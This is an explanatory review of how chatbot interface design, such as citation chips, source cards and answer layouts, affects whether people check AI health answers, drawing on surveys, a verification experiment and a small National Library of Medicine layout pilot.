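# How interface design affects whether people check chatbot health answers

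## What does checking a chatbot's health answer involve?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary prose. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Many people now ask them about symptoms, test results and medicines. Checking, or verification behaviour, means testing an answer before acting on it, for example by opening a source, searching elsewhere or asking a professional such as a pharmacist. The interface, meaning everything the program shows on the screen and the ways a person can respond to it, can make each of these easier or harder.

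Using AI for health information is common and growing. The US health policy organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 adults in May and found that 29% use AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 34% of US adults ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all US adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, so some of these answers lead directly to a decision.

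The companies' own figures are much larger, though hard to compare. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) counts questions rather than people, and reports over 50 million health questions a day across all of Microsoft's consumer products.

### One answer in place of a list

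Someone who types "ibuprofen blood pressure tablets" into a traditional search engine sees a ranked list of links, each with a title, a web address and a line or two of text, and has to pick one before reading anything at length. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* (Cho and Lim, 2026) points out that this lets people compare publishers before they choose a document. A chatbot presents the finished answer first, in fluent prose, with the sources as secondary items around it, so a reader can get everything she came for without looking at a source.

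A list of search results showed readers who published each page, though anyone could still click the top result and believe it. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) write that a wrong sentence in a chatbot's answer can be as polished as a correct one, so the reader gets no sign that anything is wrong. They add that when a chatbot synthesizes information, it can reduce guidance that depends on circumstances to a simple claim.

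The difference between chatbots and web search is shrinking. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes, and that 59% see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer with a web search may therefore find another AI-written answer at the top of the page, which makes the check less independent than it looks.

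### What the products show beside an answer

A source cue is any mark on the screen that points to a source. Cho and Lim looked at six chatbot services in March 2026 and found four recurring forms: small labelled chips at the end of a sentence, a row of cards above the answer, a panel beside it, and bare web addresses underneath. Services often combined several in one answer. A service's display could also vary between model versions, subscription levels and even sessions with the same question. By July, Gemini had added chips for individual claims, and Grok showed a preview of the cited page when the user hovered over a chip. The survey was not specific to health answers.

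For health, the companies have added features of their own:

- **ChatGPT.** Since July 2026 OpenAI has been giving US users the option of connecting medical records and Apple Health data, which ChatGPT can then use in ordinary conversations. By default the user must approve each use. OpenAI encourages people to verify important information and to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider.
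- **Copilot Health.** Microsoft's equivalent also accepts health records and data from wearable devices. Gross and colleagues describe citations with links to the source material, alongside answer cards from Harvard Health. The help page, Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, carries a notice that the product is "not a substitute for professional medical advice", and limits the preview to paying US subscribers.
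- **Google Search.** AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's results, cite sources inline, and users cannot turn them off, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*. The health disclaimer was harder to find in February 2026. As reported in the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, it appeared only after the user pressed "Show more", below all the additional text and in a smaller, lighter font.
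- **America.gov.** The US government launched this chatbot in September 2026 with a promise of answers "only from official government sources". Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, put 37 questions to it and reported both right and wrong answers, so a restriction on sources does not remove the need to check.

### The steps of a check

Cho and Lim propose evaluating source displays by four stages: notice, attend, map and act. The last stage, "act", covers opening a source, assessing it and using it to verify the claim. An interface probably influences whether people open a source more than what they do afterwards, so it helps to use "act" only for opening a source and to treat judging and deciding as separate steps.

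In an invented example, a 70-year-old woman with a sore knee takes two drugs for her blood pressure, ramipril and a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed water). Her kidneys work less well than they used to. She asks a chatbot, "May I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" Its four-paragraph answer includes the sentence "Many people with well-controlled blood pressure can take ibuprofen for a few days."

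A reader first has to notice that the answer has sources. A row of source cards above the text is hard to miss. Web addresses under the fourth paragraph may sit below the edge of a phone screen, and she may stop reading before scrolling that far. In Cho and Lim's eye-tracking experiment, how soon people looked at a source varied widely by layout.

A user attends to a source cue when she looks at it long enough to learn what kind of source it is. She can do this without leaving the answer if a citation chip shows the name of a national health service and the title of the page. She can learn almost nothing about the source from a citation that shows only a number, such as "3".

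Mapping, or claim–source mapping, means working out which source should support which statement. Suppose the three cards above her answer lead to a page about ibuprofen, a page about high blood pressure and a hospital leaflet on knee pain. Any of them might be the basis for "a few days". A chip at the end of that sentence would show her which one, as would a display that highlights the sentence when she selects a card. Without either, she could open a source, find it respectable, and feel reassured about a claim it doesn't contain.

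Then she opens the page behind the cue, which researchers call click-through. A preview of the relevant passage would save her some effort, while a link that opens the top of a long leaflet in a new window on a small screen adds to it. She can also check without using a source cue, by typing the names of her drugs into a search engine or phoning a pharmacist. Cho and Lim's stages cover only checks that start from a cue on the screen. For a question about combining medicines, though, the phone call may well be the best check available, and an interface can encourage it, for instance with a line suggesting that she read her list of tablets to a pharmacist.

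To judge the page, she has to understand the relevant passage, tell whether it agrees with the answer, and decide whether the publisher is reliable, all of which take knowledge that a layout cannot supply. How well she does this depends largely on her health literacy, the ability to understand basic health information well enough to make decisions with it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, note that people looking for health information may lack the medical knowledge to verify a model's output reliably. Highlighting the supporting passage would help her find it, but if the interface highlights the sentence about a few days' use, she may stop reading before she reaches the warning about ramipril and diuretics two paragraphs further down.

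Finally, she decides whether to take the ibuprofen, choose another painkiller, or wait until she has spoken to someone. People can decide badly even after a careful check, or decide well by luck without checking at all.

### Three things that can be wrong

A check can reveal different things depending on what is wrong with the answer. The answer may be false, as when a chatbot says that ibuprofen has no effect on blood pressure, although the drug can raise it.

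A chatbot's answer may be correct even when the page it cites doesn't support it. For example, the chatbot might correctly state that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of some blood pressure tablets, but link to a page of knee exercises.

A chatbot's answer may also be true in general but wrong for the person asking. Many people with well-controlled blood pressure can take ibuprofen for a few days. But a woman with weak kidneys who takes ramipril and a diuretic should not take it without medical advice, because the three drugs together can injure the kidneys.

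The table sets these faults against the main ways of checking.

| Fault | Opening the cited page | Searching elsewhere | Asking a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is false | Reveals it if the page is accurate and covers the point | Often reveals it | Usually reveals it |
| The cited page does not support the answer | Reveals it directly | Does not reveal it | Reveals it only if the professional reads the page |
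| The answer is true in general but wrong for this person | Reveals it only if the page lists the exception and the reader recognises her own case | Reveals it only if she knows which exception to look for | Reveals it if the professional knows her history |

Opening a link reliably shows only whether the page supports the sentence. This is a useful check, since Cho and Lim cite audits that found AI search engines giving citations that did not support the statements beside them. But the woman can still end up with the wrong advice even if the page matches the answer word for word.

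Real incidents do not always fit a single category. Mexico Business News' *Google Pulls Some AI Health Summaries After Accuracy Concerns* describes a Guardian investigation of AI summaries about liver blood tests. Google removed the summaries after the Guardian found that they lacked context and could mislead patients. This resembles the case of general information that misleads a particular reader, but the Guardian also found inaccurate data in some health summaries.

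DeVerna and colleagues describe a worse outcome, in which a 60-year-old man was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. He had wanted to cut chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so nobody can establish whether the chatbot told him something false or something true that had nothing to do with food.

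Sharing records with a chatbot could reduce the number of answers that are wrong for the person asking. A chatbot with access to the woman's medication list could warn her about ramipril, but she would then need to check the list too. OpenAI cautions that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, such as when a medication stays on the list after the user has stopped taking it.

### Trust, reliance and how much to check

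Zhou and colleagues, following earlier work on automation, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Reliance on a chatbot means acting on its answer or adopting it. People often have one without the other. The woman may take the ibuprofen despite a low opinion of chatbots, because it is eleven at night and the pharmacy is shut, while her neighbour may think highly of them and still ring the doctor. Verification intention, which is what people say they would do to check an answer, similarly differs from what they actually do.

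Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Both can hurt people. For example, someone might dismiss a correct instruction to seek urgent care, and a design that made people suspicious of every answer would make this more common. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that lowering trust can lead people to avoid a system altogether without improving their decisions. They therefore aim for appropriate reliance, as do Cho and Lim, which means using the answers that deserve to be relied on and rejecting the rest.

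More checking is therefore not always better. Suppose a person asks twenty health questions in a year, two of the answers are wrong, and every check works. Checking all twenty answers catches both errors, but the other eighteen checks change nothing, and few people would keep that up when speed was one reason they asked a chatbot. Checking only five answers, including the two wrong ones, is just as safe and takes far less work. Checking fifteen but missing one of the wrong answers takes three times as much work as checking those five and protects the person less.

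The person cannot know beforehand which two answers are wrong, but she can often tell how much harm a mistake would do and how far the answer depends on her own circumstances. Both are high for the ibuprofen question and low for a question about what the word "diuretic" means. An interface could help by making checking easiest and most prominent where an error would do the most harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest that for health questions the important decision may come before the person asks, because many people cannot verify a medical answer and so need to judge whether to bring the question to a chatbot at all.

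## How often do people check, and who does?

The share of people who say they check a chatbot's health answers ranges from about a fifth to nine tenths across surveys. Much of that variation comes from what each survey counted as checking and whom it included in the percentage.

### What people report about health answers

The low figure comes from Yun and Bickmore (2025), who surveyed 297 people through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Only 63 of them had used chatbots for health information. Of those, 12 (about 19%) said they cross-checked the information, and 30 (about 48%) said they followed the advice. With so few respondents, the true rate of checking could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 11% to 30%. Some of the 30 who followed the advice may also have checked it, so the 48% figure doesn't show how many acted without checking.

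People in the same survey cross-checked information from search engines, health websites, forums and social media more often than information from chatbots. They also followed advice from those sources more often. They may have checked chatbot information less often because they didn't plan to follow it.

Newer surveys of American users give higher rates. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026) reports the results of a Harris Poll. eMarketer's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* describes a survey by Rock Health, a digital health investment and research firm. KFF asked 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 whether they had seen a professional after consulting an AI tool.

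| Survey | Whom the percentage covers | What they said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck Manuals | Users of AI for medical information | Took any step to check | 90% |
| | | Asked a professional | 41% |
| | | Cross-referenced the answer | 39% |
| | | Checked the answer's own sources | 37% |
| eMarketer | The 81% of users who took some action after an answer | Searched further to verify it | 42% |
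| | | Consulted a healthcare provider | 40% |
| KFF | Users of AI for physical health | Later saw a doctor or other provider | 58% |
| | Users of AI for mental health | Later saw a mental health professional | 42% |

The 90% figure combines every kind of step, and no single step reaches 50%. Merck Manuals also has an interest in the subject, because it publishes medical reference works and recommends them for confirming AI answers. Rock Health's percentages look similar to the Harris Poll's figures for individual steps, but they exclude users who did nothing after reading the answer. Among all users, about 34% searched further and about 32% consulted a provider.

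None of these figures measures how many answers a person checks. Someone who looked up one answer in twenty can honestly say that she checks. KFF's May 2026 poll asked about frequency only for health information from social media, and 36% of the people who use it said they verify it with a doctor every time or most of the time. Surveys that are not about health also suggest that many people do not check routinely. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI-generated content, and a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on output without checking its accuracy.

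A later visit to a doctor is a particularly doubtful sign that someone checked a chatbot's answer. The woman with the sore knee could take the ibuprofen tonight, see her doctor about the knee in two weeks and never mention the chatbot, and KFF's question would still count the visit. Many people use the chatbot to prepare for an appointment. In the same poll, 41% of users said a major reason for using AI was wanting to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) describes a survey of more than 5,500 adults in which more than half of those using AI for health did so before or after seeing a doctor.

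Sometimes people use a chatbot as a second opinion, after searching the web. For *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, Mendel, Singh and colleagues surveyed 281 people in February 2024 who used both chatbots and search engines for health. Of these, 62% went to a search engine first and 14% to a chatbot. Those habits have probably shifted since, but a person who has already read two websites may see no need to reread them after the chatbot gives the same answer.

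An April 2025 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of over 1,600 US adults also covered the AI summaries above search results. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Health Info Seen as Reliable by Most, Yet Concerns Linger* reports that about 65% of those who search for health information online go on to follow links to websites or other resources. They may be following links as part of an ordinary search, though, rather than to check the AI summary.

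### Clicking from a news answer to its source

In one comparison of news use, chatbots appear to discourage people from opening sources. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of respondents across 27 countries and territories always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media.

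These percentages cover everyone in the survey, but only 9% get news from a chatbot. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) gives the rates among users: 42% for chatbots, 44% for search and 36% for social media. Since 42% of 9% is just under 4%, nearly all of the gap exists because so few people use chatbots for news.

People who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in it, with 38% belonging to the institute's most engaged group, compared with 22% of all respondents. The same people might click through to sources even more from a search engine, so the survey doesn't show that chatbots and search engines are equally good at sending people to sources. The data are also self-reported, and the institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds better.

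People may also click through for reasons other than doubt. Among chatbot users who click through, 51% said they wanted more detail, compared with 59% of search users. Chatbot users were more likely than search users to say they wanted to verify the story or learn about its source. People may have different reasons for clicking when they ask about health, so these news figures are at best a rough guide.

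### An experiment with web search always available

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, observed people's behavior rather than relying on their memory of it. They recruited 231 people through Prolific and kept 199 after removing those who failed attention checks or made little effort. The participants were 46 years old on average, and about half used chatbots every day.

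Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with four options, on general knowledge rather than health. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model had already answered each question when the page opened, and participants had to wait at least ten seconds before moving on. For each person, the chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three, in a random arrangement. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The researchers counted bottlenose dolphins as correct, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. Participants earned ten pence per question on top of their hourly pay.

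Half the study design varied the chatbot's tone. Some participants saw plain answers, while others saw the same content rewritten with emojis and emotional words, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Below the chatbot, a "Web Search" button opened Google results for the question. Participants could also message the chatbot or use any other site or AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

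Participants were much more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was right. Based on the fitted statistical model, a typical participant with the plain chatbot answered about 70% of questions correctly when it was right and about 25% when it was wrong. The second figure is close to chance for four options, although the questions varied widely in difficulty. A matching model for agreement estimates that the same person chose the chatbot's wrong answer roughly 40% of the time. The search button therefore did not prevent overreliance, and people also rejected many right answers.

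### Some always checked and some never did

The researchers counted the questions, out of six, for which each person visited at least one page that was not an AI tool. Of the 199 participants, 82 did so for all six questions and 63 for none. Only 54, or 27%, checked some answers and not others.

Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere, and neither did the particular question, the person's familiarity with the topic or the chatbot's manner. The strongest predictor was general trust in chatbots. In the fitted model, scoring a little over one point higher on the seven-point trust scale was associated with more than 90% lower odds of visiting a non-AI page. High-trust participants were more willing to ask the chatbot a follow-up question, but this is a poor way to check its own answer.

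The only other significant predictor was how hard people thought the question was for the chatbot. People who thought it was hard were more likely to visit a non-AI page. They were also much more likely to reject the chatbot's answer, including when it was right, so they were not very good at judging when to doubt it.

Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the six questions, although they treat it as something people had beforehand. Someone who had looked up an answer and found the chatbot was wrong might have reported lower trust as a result. Trust probably reduces checking, since people have little reason to test what they already believe, but this experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of checking on trust.

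People also described themselves as more selective than they were. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong, and 33 said they always checked. The browser record shows that more people checked every time, and fewer checked selectively, than said they did. Some of those who said they checked selectively may have found all six questions doubtful because the topics were obscure.

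### A warm manner and a second AI

The warm manner did not change how often people checked, but it raised agreement with wrong answers. The odds of agreeing (the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing) roughly doubled. For example, that would raise a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 57%. The estimate is imprecise, and the data fit anything from a very small increase in the odds to a nearly fourfold one.

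Yazan and colleagues think warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when its answer conflicts with what they find elsewhere. However, the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may just make people more agreeable in general. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining their decisions, and four counted it against the chatbot. The researchers infer that warmth mostly influenced people without their noticing.

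For health answers, this would matter most when a chatbot gives bad advice in a reassuring tone. A friendly reply about ibuprofen could make the woman less inclined to believe the leaflet in the box, even if she reads it. But nobody in this experiment faced a medical decision, and the plain chatbot already scored above the midpoint for warmth, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one.

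More surprisingly, participants who consulted more AI tools, including other chatbots and AI search summaries, gave more correct answers, while those who visited more ordinary websites did not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI can be useful, because it can combine many sources with little effort from the user.

The researchers' further analysis weakens that advice. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate than people who used fewer, but a given person was no more accurate on questions where they used more than usual. People who are good at such tasks may therefore tend to use more AI sources, without the extra sources causing their better answers. Consulting other AI tools was clearly associated with accuracy on questions where the chatbot was right, but there was no significant association where it was wrong. This suggests that a second AI mainly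 helped people accept correct answers.

The questions also made it harder to check answers by searching the web. The researchers chose topics on which sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results. Someone who searched to check "Asian elephants" could easily find a page with the same answer. Someone checking a medicine is in a better position if she goes to a national health service's website and the page covers her case.

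### Age, experience and health literacy

Young adults seem to follow up less with professionals. In KFF's poll from early 2026, 36% of adults aged 18 to 29 had used AI for physical health in the past year, and 21% of adults that age had done so without seeing a doctor afterwards. So more than half of the young users did not follow up, compared with 42% of users of all ages. Part of the reason is access to care. Among users under 30, 38% said having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment was a major reason for turning to AI, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. An interface that advises users to ask their doctor does little for those who don't have one, though a pharmacist may be easier to reach.

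It is unclear whether younger people also open fewer sources. Yazan and colleagues did not test age separately. They left it out of their models because older participants tended to know less about chatbots, although that correlation was weak.

Experience with chatbots may make people less likely to check answers but better at finding the right one when the chatbot is wrong. Frequent users in the experiment trusted chatbots more, and people with more trust checked less. Frequent users also scored higher on chatbot literacy, which the researchers measured by asking how well people understood terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt". Chatbot literacy did not predict checking, but people with more of it were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at weighing what they found.

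Confidence also rises with use. In KFF's May poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly felt able to tell whether health information from AI was true, compared with 51% of those who used it less often or never. Younger adults, graduates and people with higher incomes were also more confident. KFF did not test whether this confidence was justified, but confident people may check less either way.

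Yazan and colleagues measured only knowledge of chatbots, so their results cannot show whether people with higher health literacy check more. Someone can know what a hallucination is in a language model without knowing what a diuretic is. Higher health literacy could lead people to check more, because they may spot more reasons for doubt, or to check less, because they may feel less need to look things up.

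### What a habit leaves for design to change

A better interface could probably change the behaviour of more people than the 54, about a quarter, who sometimes checked. Those 54 would be the limit only if checking were a fixed habit. Everyone in the experiment used the same screen, apart from differences in the chatbot's manner, so the results show how people differ under one design but not how much another design would change their checking. Similarly, people differ widely in how often they take the stairs, but nearly all would take them more if the lift were slower.

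How often people check may also depend on the stakes. Six trivia questions at ten pence each gave people little reason to vary their effort. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT, and 11% said they adjusted their trust to the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%." These were open answers, so others may do the same without having mentioned it. People who never check trivia answers might still ask a pharmacist about their medication.

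Design can also help without making anyone check more often. A direct link to a reliable passage might have made checking more useful for the 82 people who looked elsewhere every time. Features that require opening another page would probably do little for the 63 who never looked, so a plainer style or better information inside the answer seems more promising for them.

Even the people who did check rarely used the chatbot's sources. The researchers told the chatbot to include links with every answer, but those links accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited. The "Web Search" button was right below the chatbot, so people may have passed over the links because searching was easier.

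## Does a different layout make people open the evidence behind a health answer?

In a pilot study at the US National Library of Medicine, none of the layouts tested got people to open the evidence behind health answers consistently. *Will Gen Z users look for evidence to verify QA System-generated answers?* (Gayen, Demner-Fushman and Gupta, 2025) tested whether people would use a chatbot's links more if the links were beside the sentences they support or were easier to see, and recorded what people clicked. Only eight people took part, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

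### Eight people, eight scenarios, eight layouts

The participants were summer interns, from incoming college freshmen to graduate students. The researchers chose this age group because a national survey had found young adults particularly vulnerable to health misinformation on social media. On a health literacy test of how well people interpret medical data, one intern scored basic, five intermediate and two high.

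Each intern worked through eight health scenarios, each with a question, an answer and some related pictures. The researchers had written the answers beforehand from reliable sources, so the interns were not using a working chatbot, and the answers were not meant to contain errors.

The interns had instructions to explore the answer and its evidence until they felt able to act. On the next screen, they chose what to do from a list. In a scenario about a painful elbow, one option was to rest it, apply heat or cold and take more painkillers. The other four were to ask a doctor for advice, for a steroid injection, about experimental treatments such as acupuncture, or for a referral to a surgeon. Asking a doctor is also a way to check the answer, but here it counted only as a decision.

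Gayen and colleagues scored these decisions in two ways. Strict scoring gave one point for the best option and nothing for the rest. Lenient scoring gave two points for the best option and one for the second best.

The layouts differed in three features:

- **Answer text.** The answer appeared either as one block with the references after it, or sentence by sentence with references in between. The second version makes claim–source mapping easier.
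- **Pictures.** A scrolling bar of images ran either horizontally or vertically.
- **Links.** The links were either plain text or had icons to make them stand out.

The researchers combined two versions of each of three features into eight layouts, labelled A to H. In every layout, links led to reputable websites for patients, and separate pop-ups showed the scientific publications behind them.

Current products are closer to the interleaved version. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that all nine chatbots reviewed put references within the text. But a small citation chip at the end of a sentence interrupts reading less than a full reference does, so the match is only approximate.

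### How a Latin square shares out the layouts

Participants could not usefully judge the same scenario in all eight layouts, because they would already know the answer after the first. The researchers therefore used a Latin square, a grid in which each symbol occurs once in every row and once in every column, like the digits in a solved sudoku (Richardson, 2018, *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research*).

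The pilot assigned layouts using a grid in which each row was a person, each column a scenario and each letter a layout. Participant 1 saw scenario 1 in layout A, scenario 2 in layout B and scenario 3 in layout H, while participant 2 saw them in layouts B, C and A. Every person used each layout once, and every scenario appeared in each layout once. An intern who clicked unusually often, or a scenario that was unusually hard, would therefore affect all eight layouts equally.

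The design needs only 64 screens, rather than one for each of the 512 possible combinations of person, scenario and layout, but it assumes that a layout works about equally well for every person and every scenario. If icons helped people with difficult treatment decisions but made no difference to simple factual questions, the analysis would mix that pattern into its other results. Richardson also points out that with only one person in each row, researchers must use the leftover variation as their measure of chance and cannot test whether it is suitable for that.

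Gayen and colleagues included people, scenarios and layouts in their analysis, as their Latin square design requires. Richardson found that only 17 of 42 educational studies using Latin squares reported including the factors their analysis needed.

It is less clear whether the pilot balanced the order of the scenarios. Its grid is identical to one made with the method in MacKenzie's *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs*, where the columns are positions in time. If the pilot's columns were also positions in time, every intern saw scenario 1 first and scenario 8 last. The researchers write that they chose the design to remove order effects for both layouts and scenarios, but they do not report the order in which each intern saw the scenarios.

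### Did any layout do better?

Layout had no detectable effect on the interns' decisions. The researchers used an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between layouts with the variation left after accounting for people and scenarios. The resulting ratio, F, is around 1 when layouts differ only by chance. Under strict scoring, F was 1.44 (p = 0.21), meaning that gaps at least this large would turn up about one time in five if layout made no difference. Under lenient scoring, F was 1.04.

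The published tests cover decisions and time spent, but not clicks. The conclusion that people ignored the links "independently of the interface design" therefore rests on the raw counts. Combining the published grid with the click records gives these totals:

| Layout | Answer text | Pictures | Links | Link clicks | Best decisions (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One block | Vertical | Text | 15 | 4 |
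| B | Interleaved | Vertical | Text | 8 | 2 |
| C | One block | Horizontal | Text | 32 | 6 |
| D | Interleaved | Horizontal | Text | 1 | 5 |
| E | One block | Vertical | Icons | 7 | 4 |
| F | Interleaved | Vertical | Icons | 12 | 4 |
| G | One block | Horizontal | Icons | 9 | 3 |
| H | Interleaved | Horizontal | Icons | 25 | 3 |

Two participants made most of the clicks in layouts C and H, which seem to have attracted far more clicks than the other layouts. Participant 3 made 19 of the 32 clicks in layout C, and participant 8 made 23 of the 25 in layout H. Each made these clicks on a single screen, in scenario 1.

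Counting the screens on which someone clicked at least one link is safer than counting every click, because a single burst of clicking then counts only once. People clicked a link on 12 of the 32 screens with a block of text and 8 of the 32 interleaved ones. They did so on 11 of the 32 screens with plain text links and 9 of the 32 with icons. Interleaving and icons should have encouraged checking, but people checked slightly less with each, though chance could easily produce gaps this small. An experiment that showed each person a single screen would need more than 200 people per version to reliably detect a difference between 12 in 32 and 8 in 32.

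Interns chose the best option six times out of eight with layout C and twice out of eight with layout B, but the differences among the layouts were again not statistically significant. (The paper's text gives layout C five correct decisions, and its summary table gives participant 2 a score of four. The detailed results give six and five respectively, and only those figures reproduce the published analysis.) This result is too uncertain to support Gayen and colleagues' suggestion that people could analyse and retain information better in layout C.

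In a focus group afterwards, the interns said they preferred layout C, which had the whole answer in one block, a horizontal picture bar and unobtrusive text links. They liked layout B least. People may like a layout because it is easy to read and still never open a source. A designer could choose layout C because people like it, since this evidence shows no sign that it reduces checking.

### Hard scenarios and fading interest

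The scenario made a clear difference to decisions, with an F of 8.34 and a p-value of 0.001. It would be easy to take this to mean that some health topics make people check more, but the test measured only how well people decided. The detailed results show how much the scenarios varied:

| Scenario | Chose the best option (of 8) | Opened a link or pop-up (of 8) | Link clicks | Median time (seconds) |
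|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 49 | 203 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 91 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 11 | 64 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 71 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 65 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 56 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 67 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 48 |

None of the eight interns chose the best option in scenario 5 or scenario 7, while seven did in scenarios 1, 3 and 4. The scenario effect therefore mostly reflects differences in difficulty, some of which may come from the questions themselves. All eight interns in scenario 7, and six in scenario 5, chose an option that the researchers rated second best. The answer on the screen may have led them to that option, or the difference between it and the best one may have been debatable.

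If the interns saw the scenarios in numerical order, they checked less as the session went on. They clicked links 49 times on scenario 1 and never on scenario 8, and the median time fell from more than three minutes to under one. Fatigue is an obvious explanation. The interns may also have been trying out an unfamiliar screen at the start, or they may have found that the first few links agreed with the answers and decided they didn't need to keep checking. A fixed order makes it impossible to separate these explanations from the effect of the scenarios' content.

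Gayen and colleagues report that three of the eight interns consistently followed links and two looked at the scientific evidence. But their detailed records show that seven opened at least one scientific pop-up and the eighth clicked two links. So every intern opened some evidence, and six did so in scenario 1. The researchers presumably meant that only two interns used the pop-ups regularly, since participants 2 and 8 made 37 of the 46 pop-up openings. Since all eight opened something, a designer might learn more by asking why people stopped.

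The instructions to explore the evidence may have increased the early clicking. But the interns were not dealing with a real illness and may have cared less than a patient would. The pilot therefore gives no reliable estimate of how often people open evidence at home.

### Did opening the evidence lead to better decisions?

Gayen and colleagues report that people who followed the links made better decisions. Of the eight interns, only participants 1, 2 and 8 clicked links on more than one scenario. Each of them chose the best option five times out of eight, while the other five interns did so two to four times. The group was small, though, and the result depends on how one defines a regular link user. Participant 3 interacted with the evidence more often than participant 1 but had the lowest score.

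The researchers also report a moderately positive correlation between interactions and decision scores. They describe it as applying to the three people who engaged with the evidence, but no correlation can be calculated for those three because their scores were identical. The reported correlation must therefore come from the full group. Across all eight people, it is about 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few people, the true value could be anywhere from moderately negative to very strongly positive.

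Much of the correlation depends on participant 8, who made 125 of the 200 recorded interactions, counting links, pop-ups and picture scrolling. Without this participant, the correlation falls to about 0.26.

Scenario 8 gives another reason to doubt that clicking caused the better decisions. All three regular link users chose the best option, compared with one of the other five, but nobody opened a link or pop-up or scrolled a picture. Nearly half of the difference in average score between the two groups comes from this scenario, so something else about these three people must explain at least that part.

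The results for individual screens further weaken the case that opening the evidence improved decisions. Interns opened a link or pop-up on 23 of the 64 screens and chose the best option on 13 of those (57%), compared with 44% of the other 41. But they opened evidence most often on scenario 1, which nearly everyone got right anyway. If opening the evidence made no difference, the eight interns' overall results on each scenario would still predict about 12 correct decisions on those 23 screens, close to the actual 13.

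A careful person might read the answer more closely, click more links and choose better, even if the clicks didn't improve the choice. The recorded times fit this explanation. Participants 1 and 8 spent about 49 and 40 minutes on the scenarios, while everyone else took 15 minutes or less. People with higher health literacy did not always click more, since participant 2 had the lowest literacy score and the second-highest number of interactions.

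Participants also had little to gain from checking, because the answers came from reliable sources and the pages would mostly have confirmed them. The researchers warn about users who "blindly accept" what they see, but the pilot cannot show overreliance, since accepting a sound answer without clicking saves time. To test whether a layout protects people from bad advice, a study would need to include some unsound answers.

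*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) had participants answer health questions using a plain list of ten search results, a list with an AI summary above it, or a conversational assistant. Participants visited few pages, which the researchers attributed to a task that asked only for a yes or no. When the AI summary was wrong, people gave fewer correct answers. This is better evidence of overreliance than anything in the pilot, but the study compared whole search tools and did not isolate the effect of the links' position or style.

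Gayen and colleagues planned to repeat their experiment with a larger and more varied group, and to add eye tracking. They do not appear to have published this follow-up as of December 2026. Other teams have since run larger layout experiments, including one in *Seeing to Think?* (2026) that asked 372 people to write an essay.

### Who should be responsible for accuracy?

Gayen and colleagues conclude that most users will not try to verify an answer, so the responsibility for getting it right falls on the system. They cite an exit survey in which only three of the eight interns said they did not trust the answers, the same three who followed the links. Seven of the eight said they would not care whether a person or a machine had produced the answer.

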